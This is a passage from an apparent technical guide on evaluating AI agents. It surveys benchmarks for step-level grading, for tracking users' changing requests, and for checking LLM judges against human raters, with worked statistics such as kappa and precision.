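If the agent in the jacket run had claimed at step 6 that the large was in stock, TRACE would count the claim as a hallucination, even though it turned out to be true, because the agent didn't check the stock until step 7.

TRACE was designed for questions with an answer to find and is less suited to jobs with a procedure to follow, so it would need some changes for customer service. The bank stores only tool results, so it would leave out the customer's request for an exchange. The efficiency measure could also count the identity check as waste, since the agent doesn't need it to work out what to tell the customer.

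To test TRACE, the researchers took correct runs from two tool-use benchmarks, GTA and m&m's, and used GPT-4o to insert flaws such as an unnecessary tool call. They kept an example only if three models all labeled it valid. They compared TRACE with a plain judge that was given the whole run but no evidence bank. The table shows how accurately each identified wasteful steps.

| Judge model | GTA, plain | GTA, TRACE | m&m's, plain | m&m's, TRACE |
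|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.1% | 94.6% | 86.1% | 85.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.5% | 94.2% | 84.4% | 86.1% |
| o3-mini | 90.2% | 94.1% | 88.1% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.6% | 90.0% | 86.5% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.7% | 70.5% | 44.6% | 64.1% |

The evidence bank clearly helps on GTA, but on m&m's only the smallest model improves by more than two points. TRACE also handles different valid routes well. On fully efficient GTA runs that differed only in the order of their tool calls, TRACE with Claude Sonnet 4 gave an average efficiency of 98.7%. PIPA, an earlier method that checks whether each step is consistent with the last, gave 77.3%.

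TRACE's accuracy on hallucinations is less impressive than it looks. It was 95–96% for all the judges except the smallest, but only 251 of the 761 GTA runs contain an inserted hallucination. If one in four steps in each of those runs is bad, a judge that never reported a hallucination would be right about 92% of the time across all the runs. The paper doesn't give this baseline. Inserted flaws may also be easier to spot than natural ones, especially since three models had to detect each flaw before it was included in the test.

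TRACE reveals differences between agents that don't show up in their success rates. GPT-4.1 and o3-mini answered 52.8% and 52.6% of GTA questions correctly, but GPT-4.1 adapted to 81% of tool failures and o3-mini to 63%. Any one measure can be misleading on its own. Mistral-7B avoided hallucination in 99.9% of its steps, mostly because it stopped when it couldn't proceed, and it answered 1.5% of questions correctly.

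### How well judges reproduce human labels

A stronger test uses mistakes that agents make naturally. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, collected 1,000 runs by five models on 200 tasks, and human experts labelled all 8,509 steps:

- **+1:** the step is correct and moves the task forward.
- **0:** the step is reasonable but has little effect, such as opening a valid web address that returns an error.
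- **−1:** the step is wrong or harmful, or repeats a failed action without a real change of approach.

The middle label means an agent doesn't lose marks for sensible exploration. In the jacket run, the stock check at step 7 would be +1 and the repeated order lookup at step 3 would probably be 0.

Errors also carry forward. If the agent had opened another customer's order at step 2, every later step that relied on that order would have scored −1 until the agent corrected the mistake. ClawTrack has no such rule, and in the fish-bag run the score recovered as soon as the agent opened the right page. Carrying errors forward avoids rewarding well-executed steps that rely on an earlier mistake, but it makes one early mistake look like many, so it is worth reporting the position of the first error separately.

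Two experts labelled each run independently. They agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a kappa of 0.767, and settled the rest by discussion. They could consult the official solution and labels from three language models, which might have influenced them. A separate group labelled 100 runs without the models' labels and matched the original labels on 84.1% of steps, which suggests that the models' labels had at most a modest effect. Access to the official solution may still have led the experts to judge early steps with hindsight.

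Fan and colleagues then asked 20 models to reproduce the labels. The best, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with reasoning, matched the labels on 81.6% of steps. In 65.8% of runs, it correctly identified the first error or correctly found none. Going by the paper's statistics, a judge that marked every step +1 would match about 63% of the labels, and several of the smaller models did worse than that. The models tended to be too positive and had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they often marked +1.

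The human labels also show why an average over steps can favour weak agents. Qwen3-4B had the lowest success rate of the five agents but a relatively high share of correct steps. It often gave up early on difficult tasks, so it had fewer chances to make mistakes.

Step labels helped somewhat in choosing between runs. On GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, the researchers had a judge pick one of eight attempts at each question. With DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode as the judge, choosing by predicted success alone gave 56.6% accuracy, and using step labels to choose among the predicted successes gave 64.2%. This two-stage method also improved accuracy with the other four judges. However, the percentages are all consistent with a set of 53 questions, so the improvement amounts to four more correct answers with DeepSeek-V3.2 and one more with Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

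Newer judges are still better at some judgments than others. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 67,264 human labels for computer tasks in *OSWorld-Pro* and compared them with labels from GPT-5.6 Sol. They used macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives rare and common labels equal weight. The model scored 94.3 on judging whether a step completed a subgoal, close to the human score of 97.6, but 74.7 on judging whether a step made progress, where people scored 94.1. Some judgments about progress are open to interpretation, such as when an edit adds a feature to a program but also introduces a bug. A rubric can settle these cases in advance, for instance by giving such an edit half marks.

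## Measuring how an agent follows changes in what the user wants

To score a step, a grader has to know what the user wanted at the time. In the jacket run, the refund policy lookup would have been sensible one step earlier, before the customer asked for an exchange. The evaluator therefore needs a record of what the user wanted and when.

### Four kinds of message

A customer who has asked for a refund might add any of the following.

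| Event | What the customer writes | What the agent should now do |
|---|---|---|
| A detail revealed late | "It's the blue one from last week's order" | Refund the blue jacket |
| A clarification | "Just to be clear, I mean the jacket" | Refund the jacket, as before |
| A change proposed and dropped | "Could I exchange it? No, leave it as a refund" | Refund the jacket, as before |
| A change accepted | "Exchange it for a large instead" | Exchange the jacket and pay no refund |

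The user mentions an exchange in both of the last two messages but requests it in only one. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "active intent" for the requirements still in effect, as opposed to everything the user has mentioned.

It is hard to tell whether a user who adds a requirement has changed their mind or is only mentioning a detail late. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, define a late detail as something the user wanted from the start. They can script what the user wants in a test, but in a recorded session nobody knows what the customer had in mind. The agent has to meet the new requirement in both cases. The distinction matters mainly for deciding whether the agent was at fault, since it can ask for a missing size but can't foresee a change of mind.

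Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, describe changes as edits to a set of requirements. If G is the set in force, g an old requirement and g′ a new one, then

add: G becomes G ∪ {g′}

delete: G becomes G without g

replace: G becomes (G without g) ∪ {g′}

The exchange request replaces the refund request. If the customer had instead written "and can you track my other order?", that would have been an addition, and the agent would still have to issue the refund.

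### Keeping a dated list of requirements

*SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents from recorded sessions, has a practical format for such a list. It prompts a model to split a session into results that a grader can mark as met or not met, each with the numbers of the messages requesting it. Anything else the agent did or proposed goes on a separate list, so that the agent's suggestions don't become requirements.

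To grade individual steps, an evaluator also needs to note when each requirement stopped applying. The list for the jacket run might look like this.

| Requirement | Source | In force from | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify the customer's identity | Shop policy | Start | End |
| Refund the jacket | Customer | Opening message | Step 4 |
| Exchange the jacket for a large | Customer | Step 4 | End |
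| Leave no refund on record | Follows from the exchange | Step 4 | End |

The last row is easy to forget. If the agent had already paid the refund when the customer changed the request, filing the exchange alone would leave the customer with both the money and a new jacket.

The grader compares each step with the requirements that applied at that step, and the result with those that applied at the end. The jacket run gets a different score on the old list of subgoals than on the new one.

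| Original subgoals | Reached | Revised subgoals | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity verified | Yes | Identity verified | Yes |
| Order found | Yes | Order found | Yes |
| Eligibility for a return confirmed | Yes | Large in stock | Yes |
| Refund paid | No | Exchange filed | Yes |
| **Progress** | **0.75** | **Progress** | **1.0** |

Switching lists partway through can lower the agent's measured progress. After step 4 the agent had reached three of the four refund subgoals but only two of the four exchange subgoals, so its progress falls from 0.75 to 0.5 when the customer changes the request. A chart of progress should mark this change so that nobody reads the drop as the agent's mistake.

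### How quickly the agent responds

AgentChangeBench, which Rana and colleagues released in 2025, measures how long an agent takes to follow a goal shift, which is when the user changes what they want. It has 315 customer service tasks in banking, retail and air travel. The simulated user works through a scripted list of goals hidden from the agent, such as verifying an account, then reviewing transactions, then disputing one of them. The user moves to the next goal when the agent has been helpful, when it asks whether there is anything else, or after four turns on the same goal.

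The task score is a weighted average:

task score = 0.25 × facts communicated + 0.45 × actions completed + 0.30 × behavioural requirements met

The last part, behaviour, checks statements such as "the agent verified the customer's identity before unlocking the card". Actions have the largest weight because they change the company's records. On the new airline tasks, GPT-4o scored 41.8% for communication, 58.1% for actions and 76.5% for behaviour, for a weighted task score of 59.5%.

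For each shift, Rana and colleagues count the turns until the agent acknowledges the new goal, until it first calls a relevant tool, and until it achieves the goal. In the jacket run, the customer asks for the exchange at step 4. The agent acknowledges the request at step 6, checks stock at step 7 and files the exchange at step 8. If each step counts as a turn, the three counts are 2, 3 and 4. These counts depend partly on how the grader reads the run. If the refund policy page also covers exchanges, the lookup at step 5 is the first relevant tool call, and the second count is 1 instead of 3.

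#### The trouble with "recovered"

A shift counts as recovered if the agent acknowledges it and doesn't transfer the customer to a human. The agent doesn't have to achieve the new goal or even call a tool. If the jacket agent had acknowledged the exchange at step 6 and then closed the chat, the shift would still have counted as recovered.

The airline results show how misleading this can be. Both models are long out of date, but the problem with the measure doesn't depend on which model is tested.

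| Model | Shifts | Recovered | Transferred to a human | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90 | 92.2% | 7.8% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 101 | 79.2% | 19.8% | 69.9% |

GPT-4o recovered more often but completed less of the work. The recovery and transfer rates add up to almost 100% for both models, and to at least 98.5% in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and task set that have results. Agents nearly always acknowledged the new goal, so the recovery rate mostly measures how rarely they transferred the customer.

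Transferring the user to a human can also be the right decision. In one published run, an agent tried to file a dispute for a banking customer and got an error. The customer then asked about wire transfer limits, which the agent had no tool to look up, so it passed both problems to a human. The rule counts this as a failure to recover, although most customers would prefer being transferred to getting a polite reply that doesn't help.

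The recovery rate is hard to interpret for two other reasons. First, some of the scripted shifts aren't changes of mind. In the same banking run, the customer's first message asked to unlock a card and then dispute a charge, so moving on to the dispute was the second part of the original request. Second, the script defines the goals in advance, but a language model identifies the shifts afterwards by reading the conversation. On the new retail tasks, it found 50 shifts for GPT-4o and 134 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gap could be due to missed shifts, conversations that ended early or a different number of runs, but in any case the two recovery rates don't cover the same events.

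#### Success within a set number of actions

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, use a stricter measure. They count the share of runs that meet the final request within k actions of the change:

SR(k) = runs that succeed within k actions of the change / all runs

The jacket run would count as a success at k = 4 but not at k = 3. An agent that never does what the user now wants still counts in the denominator, but an average recovery time can leave it out.

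InterruptBench has 165 tasks on simulated websites. For each task, the researchers recorded a run on the user's initial request, replayed the first 60% of it, and then inserted a message that added, revised or withdrew a requirement. When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in about 50% of runs within 10 actions and 55% within 30. Most of the agents' improvement came in the first 10 actions, so allowing many more would rarely have helped.

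The benchmark also includes a control in which the agent never receives the message but the checker still tests for the final request. When the user added requirements, Opus passed 91 tasks with the message and 22 without it. It passed 21 tasks both ways, so nearly a quarter of its 91 successes aren't evidence that it used the new information. Control runs almost never passed when the user revised a requirement. They passed more often when the user withdrew one, perhaps because a result that still meets the withdrawn requirement is often acceptable.

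Zou and colleagues designed the messages in InterruptBench so that they never invalidate work the agent has already done. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether an agent can undo its work, which is one of the hardest parts of following a change.

### Separating a change of mind from a long conversation

An agent might fail after the user's goal changes because it didn't follow the change, because the new task is harder, or because the conversation has become long. Chen and colleagues built the Intent-Eval benchmark to separate these causes. Its 414 tasks cover writing tool calls, programming, querying databases, and school mathematics.

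One task says that a chef bought four bags of onions, that each bag weighs 50 pounds and that a pound costs $1.50. The chef spent $300. A simulated user reveals these facts one at a time, in four versions of the conversation:

- **Original:** the user only reveals the facts.
- **Neutral:** the user also asks two questions about the number of bags without changing it.
- **Retained:** the user suggests two bags and then rejects the idea. The answer is still $300.
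- **Revised:** the user suggests two bags and then accepts the idea. The answer is now $150.

As a control, the models also received each task in a single message. The table shows mean accuracy over eight models.

| Version | One message | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Original task | 91.7% | 55.4% |
| Neutral questions added | Not tested | 51.0% |
| Change accepted | 85.1% | 49.9% |
| Change rejected | 84.2% | 47.4% |

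The revised tasks were not noticeably harder in themselves. When a single message stated the revised task directly, without a proposal, accuracy was 90.9%.

Spreading an unchanged task over several turns caused by far the largest loss, 36.3 percentage points. The simulated user may account for some of this. Intent-Eval adapted its simulator from an earlier benchmark, which *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) criticizes for simulating users who never correct a model's wrong assumptions.

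The neutral version is the fairest baseline for both kinds of change because it adds the same number of user messages. Accuracy was 1.1 points lower than in the neutral version after an accepted change and 3.6 points lower after a rejected one. These differences are small, but the effect of rejected changes grew with repetition. In a test of four models, four rounds of proposing and rejecting a change lowered accuracy by 20.8 points from the original version, while four rounds of neutral questions lowered it by 8.1. This larger gap is better evidence that rejected changes reduce accuracy by more than the extra messages alone do.

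Models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Over all 414 tasks, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 48.8% in the original version to 30.2% after a rejected change. Claude Sonnet 5's fell only from 61.1% to 58.2%, and it was 62.1% after an accepted change. Its accuracy dropped most after the neutral questions, to 54.1%, mainly because of the programming tasks. A stronger model may therefore handle the change itself well and still lose accuracy as the conversation goes on.

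#### Looking for the outdated requirement

If a model has followed an outdated requirement, its answer may contain traces of it. Chen and colleagues used scripts to search for outdated content in cases that ten models got right in the original version but wrong after a proposed change. The rejected value appeared in 59.6% of the new errors after a rejection, and the replaced value appeared in 31.0% of those after an acceptance.

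Some of these are clear mistakes. In one task, two people each complete 20 jobs, the first at $0.80 per job and the second at $0.50, and the question is how much more the first one earns. The user suggested $0.90 for the first person and then rejected it, but GPT-5.6 Luna used $0.90 and answered $8 instead of $6. In other cases the evidence is weaker because the scripts also searched explanations and code comments, so they would count an answer that mentions the rejected value only to dismiss it. The scripts searched only wrong answers, so we can't tell whether rejected values appear less often in correct ones.

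Intent-Eval scores only the final response, so it can't show whether an agent acted on a proposal before the user had decided, or how long it took to drop an outdated requirement. In the tool tasks, the script compares the calls the model writes with the correct ones, so a wrong call has no lasting effect. A real agent might cancel an order while the customer is still thinking aloud, and a correct final message wouldn't undo the cancellation.

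#### Other ways to control for length

Zhang and colleagues found that changes in what the user wanted had a much larger effect in their benchmark, IntentFlux. On 125 tasks, the mean score was 0.778 when the model received the final request in one message. It was 0.734 when the same request came first and the user then sent messages confirming that nothing had changed. It was 0.469 in equally long conversations with real changes.

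Length alone therefore doesn't explain the loss. But the control gives the whole request at the start, while the conversations with changes deliver it in pieces. Results from Intent-Eval suggest that receiving a task in pieces can hurt performance more than changing it, so some of the drop from 0.734 to 0.469 may not come from outdated requirements. Zhang and colleagues caution that the gap between conversations with changes and a single complete message doesn't isolate one cause.

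They also tested whether an explicit list of active requirements helps. A separate model kept the list up to date and gave it to the agent, which raised the mean score from 0.367 to 0.467. With a perfectly accurate list, the score was 0.549, still well below 0.778. Knowing what the user wants is evidently not enough, perhaps because the agent can still see the outdated conversation. Evaluators can use the same design to diagnose failures. If an agent fails a task but passes when given the correct list, it probably lost track of the request.

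In a test with live tools, changes in what the user wanted lowered the agent's partial-credit score by 0.103, but the gap disappeared when the simulated user restated the full request at the end. A final restatement can therefore hide an agent's difficulty in following changes. Some real users give one, but many don't, so a test of this ability should leave it out.

Tack and colleagues tested changes in what the user wants on longer tasks, including 50 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In each conversation, the user added two details late, revised two requirements and switched twice from a related task. Each conversation ended with the original benchmark task. The table shows some of the results.

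| Model | Success, one message | Success, changing request |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 84% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 86% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76% | 76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 0% |

With 50 tasks, each task is worth two points, so Gemini lost one task and GPT-5.5 lost three. GPT-5.1 often ran out of its 100 tool calls per turn, so its zero doesn't necessarily mean that it can't follow changes. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 had 200 calls per turn because they reached the limit more easily, so the table doesn't compare the models on equal terms. When an agent fails after a change, the evaluator should first check whether it ran out of tool calls.

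### Information that changes while the agent works

In all of these tests, the user tells the agent about the change. *EgoUseBench* tests agents when the situation changes and nobody tells them. The agents work on simulated websites while watching first-person video, as an assistant in smart glasses might. For example, a person preparing a snack asks the agent to order the same tortillas, and a later view of the package shows that the agent chose the wrong ones.

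The main test has 200 tasks of three kinds. In 142, the user revises the request. In 30, the request stays the same but new video may show that an earlier choice was wrong. In the other 28, the request is ambiguous and the agent can ask a question. Six models attempted every task under three conditions.

| What the agent receives | Mean success |
|---|---|
| The final requirements in writing | 86.1% |
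| The whole video and all requests before starting | 64.2% |
| Video and requests that arrive during the work | 63.4% |

Success was 22.7 points lower with live updates than with written requirements, but almost all of this gap was present even when the agents received everything in advance. Receiving the information during the work lowered success by only 0.8 points on average. Most of the difficulty seems to have come from working out what the user meant from a video.

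That average includes both changes that someone announces and changes that the agent has to notice, and success differed between the two. With live updates, mean success was 75.0% when the user asked to replace one item with another and 50.0% when only the video showed that an item needed replacing. These figures come from just 14 and 15 tasks, respectively, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but none of the six models did better on the unannounced replacements.

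The timing of a change also mattered. On 98 tasks with revised requests, the researchers compared changes that arrived while the agent was still working and changes that arrived after it had finished.

| Model | Success, change during work | Success, change after finishing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 89.8% | 81.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 73.5% | 53.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 44.9% | 29.6% |

In most of the tasks that DeepSeek failed only when the change came late, it found a suitable new item but left the old one in place. An agent in the clothing shop would make the same mistake if it filed the exchange without reversing a refund. This mistake needs a different fix from ignoring the change. In an analysis of failed runs, the most common problem for GPT-6.1 Terra and DeepSeek was pursuing an unclear or outdated target, which accounted for 45.7% of their failures with live updates.

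An overall success rate is a poor measure of whether agents can undo their work. Only 14.6% of the updates to the user's request arrived when the website already satisfied the old request and had to change to satisfy the new one. In other cases, the agent might not have chosen anything yet and could just follow the latest instruction. Evaluators should separately report results for cases where the agent must undo earlier work.

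Because only the final state counts, an agent can also pass by luck. In some tasks the later video confirms the agent's first choice, so an agent that ignored the video would still pass. The researchers therefore compare the time of each update with the time of the agent's first selection, and look at the website before and after. This shows whether the agent changed its selection, though an agent that didn't may have decided to keep it after considering the update.

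### Finding changes in recorded sessions

The evaluator knows when the user changes the request in a scripted test, but in real sessions someone has to find the changes, which may be fairly rare. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports on almost 18,000 sessions between software developers and coding agents. A language model sorted users into types, including the "mind changer", who redirects the goal during the session. Mind changers accounted for 4.6% of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, and 8.0% of the others.

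In one session, the developer asked the agent to hide a command and later to remove it completely. Many other sessions contain repeated corrections with no change of goal. The classifier's instructions distinguish goal changes from corrections by whether the user revises what the agent should achieve or only how it carries out the work.

The percentages are rough. Two people agreed on the user type in 71 of 90 sessions, with a kappa of 0.66, and the model matched their final labels 69% of the time. Each session gets a single label for the user's dominant behaviour, so a session with one change and many corrections might not be counted as one where the user changed their mind. The logs come from developers who chose to publish them, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool. Customers in a shop may change their minds more or less often than these developers.

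The share of messages that push back against the agent is much higher, at about 46%, but it would be a poor estimate of how often goals change because it includes reports that the code doesn't work and complaints that the agent misunderstood. Even the narrower category of "correction" combines misunderstandings with new requirements. For example, "I said a large, not a medium" points to a mistake by the agent, while "Make it a medium instead" is a change of mind, and the agent shouldn't lose marks for its earlier work on the large.

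Changes in what the user wants are harder to detect automatically because they are rare. Suppose 7 of every 100 sessions contain a change, and a detector flags 80% of those sessions but also 10% of the others. It would flag about 15 sessions, and fewer than 6 of them would contain a real change. A measure of recovery based on the flagged sessions would therefore mostly reflect sessions where nothing had changed.

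Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, have a method that reduces false alarms. They were looking for misunderstandings between developers and agents in 20,574 sessions, some of them from SWE-chat, but the same steps would suit goal changes:

1. A language model reads the whole session, because a complaint in turn 8 may only make sense next to an instruction in turn 3. Long agent messages can be shortened, but the user's messages stay complete.
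2. For each event, the model has to quote the relevant messages and give their turn numbers.
3. A second pass checks whether the quotations support the claim and removes the event if they don't.
4. People check a sample for false alarms and for missed events.

The second pass kept only 16,118 of 29,896 events, or 53.9%. Many rejected events were based on the model's own standard for how an agent should behave, although the developer hadn't objected. Others attributed a problem to the agent that couldn't be verified from the log. Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining events and accepted 93%. They also checked 30 sessions for missed events and rated completeness 1.77 out of 2 on average.

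Those results are encouraging, but they apply to misunderstandings that the developer complained about, and goals sometimes change without a complaint. A developer might accept the agent's work with "fine, let's move on" and never return to the original plan, and it may be unclear whether the old requirement still applies. Tang and colleagues also exclude anything that happens outside the conversation, such as a developer editing the code without telling the agent. An evaluator who adapts the method should have people label a new sample of goal changes and let them mark a requirement as "unclear" instead of making them choose between active and dropped.

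## Checking graders against expert raters

Evaluators can test any grader against human labels, whether it detects goal changes, measures progress or scores the quality of steps. The test is only as reliable as the labels, so most of the effort goes into the rating study.

### Running a rating study

The evaluator starts by sampling runs from several agents, on both easy and hard tasks. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) took 20 runs from each of five agent set-ups. *iOSWorld* (2026) checked its judge on 128 runs, all from Claude Opus 4.6, so the judge might do worse on agents that fail in other ways. If successes are rare, the evaluator should deliberately include more of them and report how common they were in the original set of runs.

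Each question for raters should cover only one thing. Rosset and colleagues collect separate labels for process and outcome, because an agent can do everything right and still be stopped by a login page. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), raters also mark the step that caused a failure and the step where the agent first recognized it. The raters cite the steps that support each label, which makes disagreements easier to settle.

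At least two people should label each run, or each run in a random subset, without seeing the automatic score or each other's answers. *LocalLSTC* (2026) also hid which method produced each run. When raters judge the process, it makes sense to hide the final outcome until they have marked the steps.

Evaluators also have to decide how much evidence the raters see. *MM-ToolSandBox* gave its raters exactly the evidence the judge had, which tests how well the judge interprets it. But if that evidence lacks a crucial screenshot, the raters and the judge may make the same mistake. Raters who are meant to establish what happened should see all the available evidence.

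Careful labelling takes a lot of time. For OSWorld-Pro, Wang and colleagues needed 5 to 20 hours of an annotator's time per task. An experienced reviewer labelled the same run before seeing the annotator's work, and their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.847 on whether a subgoal was feasible to 0.987 on which subgoal a step targeted.

The evaluator should calculate the raters' agreement before they discuss their differences, and then compare the grader with each rater. In *LocalLSTC*, two people labelled 185 runs, and their kappa was 0.751 on whether any of seven labels applied. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed less with each of them than they did with each other, with kappas of 0.632 and 0.637. The ClawTrack judge came closer to the agreement among experts, with a kappa of 0.851 compared with 0.874 among Wu and colleagues' three experts.

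A grader can be good enough to compare agents but too noisy to grade single runs. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark of experiment planning, compared a judge's scores for one skill with those of two experts. On individual runs, the judge's rank correlations with the experts were 0.590 and 0.723. The experts' correlation with each other was 0.651. When the scores were averaged for each model, the judge's correlations rose to 0.862 and 0.920.

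Finally, an evaluator who uses the labels to improve the grader needs new labels to test it. Rosset and colleagues compared successive versions of their grader with human judgments and raised kappa from near zero to about 0.7. Repeated tuning like this can fit the grader to the quirks of particular raters, so the final kappa should come from runs that weren't used for tuning.

### When 90% agreement means little

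Suppose two raters judge 100 runs by a weak agent.

| | Rater B: pass | Rater B: fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: pass** | 2 | 5 |
| **Rater A: fail** | 5 | 88 |

The two raters agree on 90 of the 100 runs. Each passes 7% of runs, so they would agree by chance on 0.07 × 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.93, or about 87%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23. Of the 12 runs that at least one rater passed, both passed only two. A grader that failed every run without reading it would agree with either rater on 93% of runs.

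Higher raw agreement can come with a lower kappa in real studies too. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, raters agreed on 98.6% of runs by the agent OpenCUA-72B and 97.7% of runs by Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, but kappa was 0.86 for OpenCUA and 0.88 for Qwen. These figures imply chance agreement of about 90% for OpenCUA and 81% for Qwen, so raw agreement was higher for OpenCUA because its verdicts were easier to agree on by chance.

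The basic version of kappa suits two raters who both put every run into unordered categories. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, recommends other statistics for other designs:

| Raters | Labels | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| The same two for every run | Categories, such as pass or fail | Cohen's kappa |
| The same two for every run | Ordered marks, such as 1–5 | Weighted kappa |
| The same two for every run | Continuous scores | Intraclass correlation for absolute agreement |
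| Three or more, equal number per run | Categories | Fleiss' kappa |
| Three or more, equal number per run | Ordered marks or continuous scores | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Number varies, or some ratings are missing | Any | Krippendorff's alpha |

An unweighted kappa treats all disagreements as equally serious. Caban criticizes AgentProcessBench for using one on step labels of −1, 0 and +1, where confusing a harmful step with a useful one should count more than confusing a neutral step with a useful one.

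Caban also surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation, of which 26 reported no recognized measure of rater agreement and another 5 gave only raw percentages. The survey deliberately included papers with poor practice, and five of the 26 had no ratings to check, so these counts aren't estimates for the whole field. Caban suggests a minimum alpha of 0.67 for exploratory work and 0.80 for decisions about deployment. These cutoffs are conventions, and a grader that barely meets one may still be unreliable on the most important label.

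### AgentRewardBench

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, collected 1,302 runs by four models on five web benchmarks. Six experts who research web agents answered three questions about the runs:

- Did the agent achieve the goal?
- Did it take unnecessary actions that could have unintended side effects?
- Did it loop through actions without making progress?

A second expert labelled GPT-4o's runs on WebArena and agreed with the first on success in 89.3% of them. The paper gives no agreement figure for the other runs or the other two questions.

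The researchers then compared 12 judges and the benchmarks' own rule-based checks with the experts on 1,106 test runs. They measured precision (the share of runs a grader passed that the experts also judged successful) and recall (the share of runs the experts judged successful that the grader also passed).

| Grader | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checks | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o, the most precise judge | 69.8% | 83.1% |
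| Qwen2.5-VL, the judge with the highest recall | 64.3% | 89.8% |

These percentages imply that the experts found 295 successes. The rules rejected 130 of them and passed 32 failures. The GPT-4o judge rejected only 50 successes but passed about 106 failures. One WebArena task was to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The rules required the exact answer "Acadia National Park", so they would fail an agent that gave the right park in a full sentence.

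A recall of 55.9% means that the rules rejected 44% of the runs experts judged successful, or 130 runs. Those 130 are 14% of the 909 runs that the rules failed. This second percentage is more comparable to the result of the audit by Dong and colleagues, in which checkers had rejected a correct solution in 10.7% of recorded failures. Most of the difference between 55.9% recall and the audit's result therefore comes from the different denominators.

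Both rule-based graders and LLM judges could rank agents in the wrong order. On WebArena, the experts gave GPT-4o a success rate of 42.3% and Qwen2.5-VL 33.3%. Qwen2.5-VL came out ahead under rule-based grading, 29.5% to 25.6%. It also came out ahead with GPT-4o as the judge, 52.6% to 50.0%, even though the judge was the same model as the other agent.

The judges did worst on side effects, which the experts found in about 72 test runs (6.5%). The GPT-4o judge caught 66 of these, but it flagged more than three quarters of all runs, so its precision was only 7.7%. Flagging every run would have given a precision of 6.5%. The GPT-4o judge was much better at detecting repetition, with 80.4% precision and 96.9% recall.

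Newer models have replaced all the judges in this study, so the judges' scores are out of date. The problem with the rules still applies, because a better judge doesn't fix an exact-match check.

### Judges for mobile agents

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, ran a similar study on phone tasks. Their dataset, MobileJudgeBench, has 931 runs by four agents on 289 Android tasks from six benchmarks. Nine graduate students labelled the runs, with two to four working independently on each. They could watch a video of the run or step through its screenshots, actions and reasoning. Pairs of raters agreed on whether a run succeeded 88.4% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.77, since 52.8% of the runs succeeded. The raters settled disagreements by discussion.

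The researchers tested six judging methods, each with five models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They adapted five of the methods from earlier benchmarks and wrote the sixth, a simple baseline, themselves.

| Method | What the judge reads | Accuracy, lowest to highest model | Tokens per run, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3, final state | Last screenshot and its screen elements | 76.4–83.8% | 2,600 |
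| A3, essential states | Screenshots, checked against a list of required states | 78.1–83.7% | 18,800 |
| AndroidArena | Text record of actions and screen elements | 79.0–88.2% | 8,500 |
| SPA-Bench | All screenshots, with the actions marked | 80.1–90.6% | 21,900 |
| AgentRewardBench | Last screenshot, screen elements and a summary of the steps | 82.8–89.3% | 3,700 |
| Simple baseline | Actions and up to 48 screenshots | 84.9–90.9% | 3,500 |

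The baseline was significantly more accurate than the elaborate methods in 15 of 25 comparisons using the same model, and significantly less accurate in none. The comparison somewhat favours the baseline, because the SPA-Bench method ran without its first stage, which needs hand-written material for each task. Still, an evaluator should probably start with the simple method and add complexity only if it improves agreement with people. Showing the judge more than the ending does help. With GPT-5-mini, the baseline's accuracy was 83.8% with only the last screenshot and 90.8% with up to 48.

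The best judge's 90.9% accuracy and the raters' 88.4% agreement measure different things, so the higher figure doesn't make the judge better than a person. The judge's accuracy is how often it matches the final labels, while the raters' agreement is how often two raters match each other, and either rater could be wrong. If raters make independent errors at the same rate, 88.4% agreement implies that a typical rater would match the correct label about 94% of the time.

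Precision is also hard to compare across studies because it depends on the proportion of runs that succeeded. With Gemini 3 Flash, the AgentRewardBench method had a precision of 88.6% on the phone tasks, compared with 69.8% for the GPT-4o judge on the web tasks. The higher proportion of successes among the phone runs, about twice that of the web runs, could explain nearly all of this difference. If the GPT-4o judge had kept its error rates on the phone runs, its precision would have been about 88%. The phone result is better mainly in recall, at 91.7% against 83.1%.

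The most accurate judge worked well for comparing agents. When the researchers ranked 24 combinations of agent and benchmark by success rate, the judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking. Less accurate judges moved some combinations by as many as 13 places.

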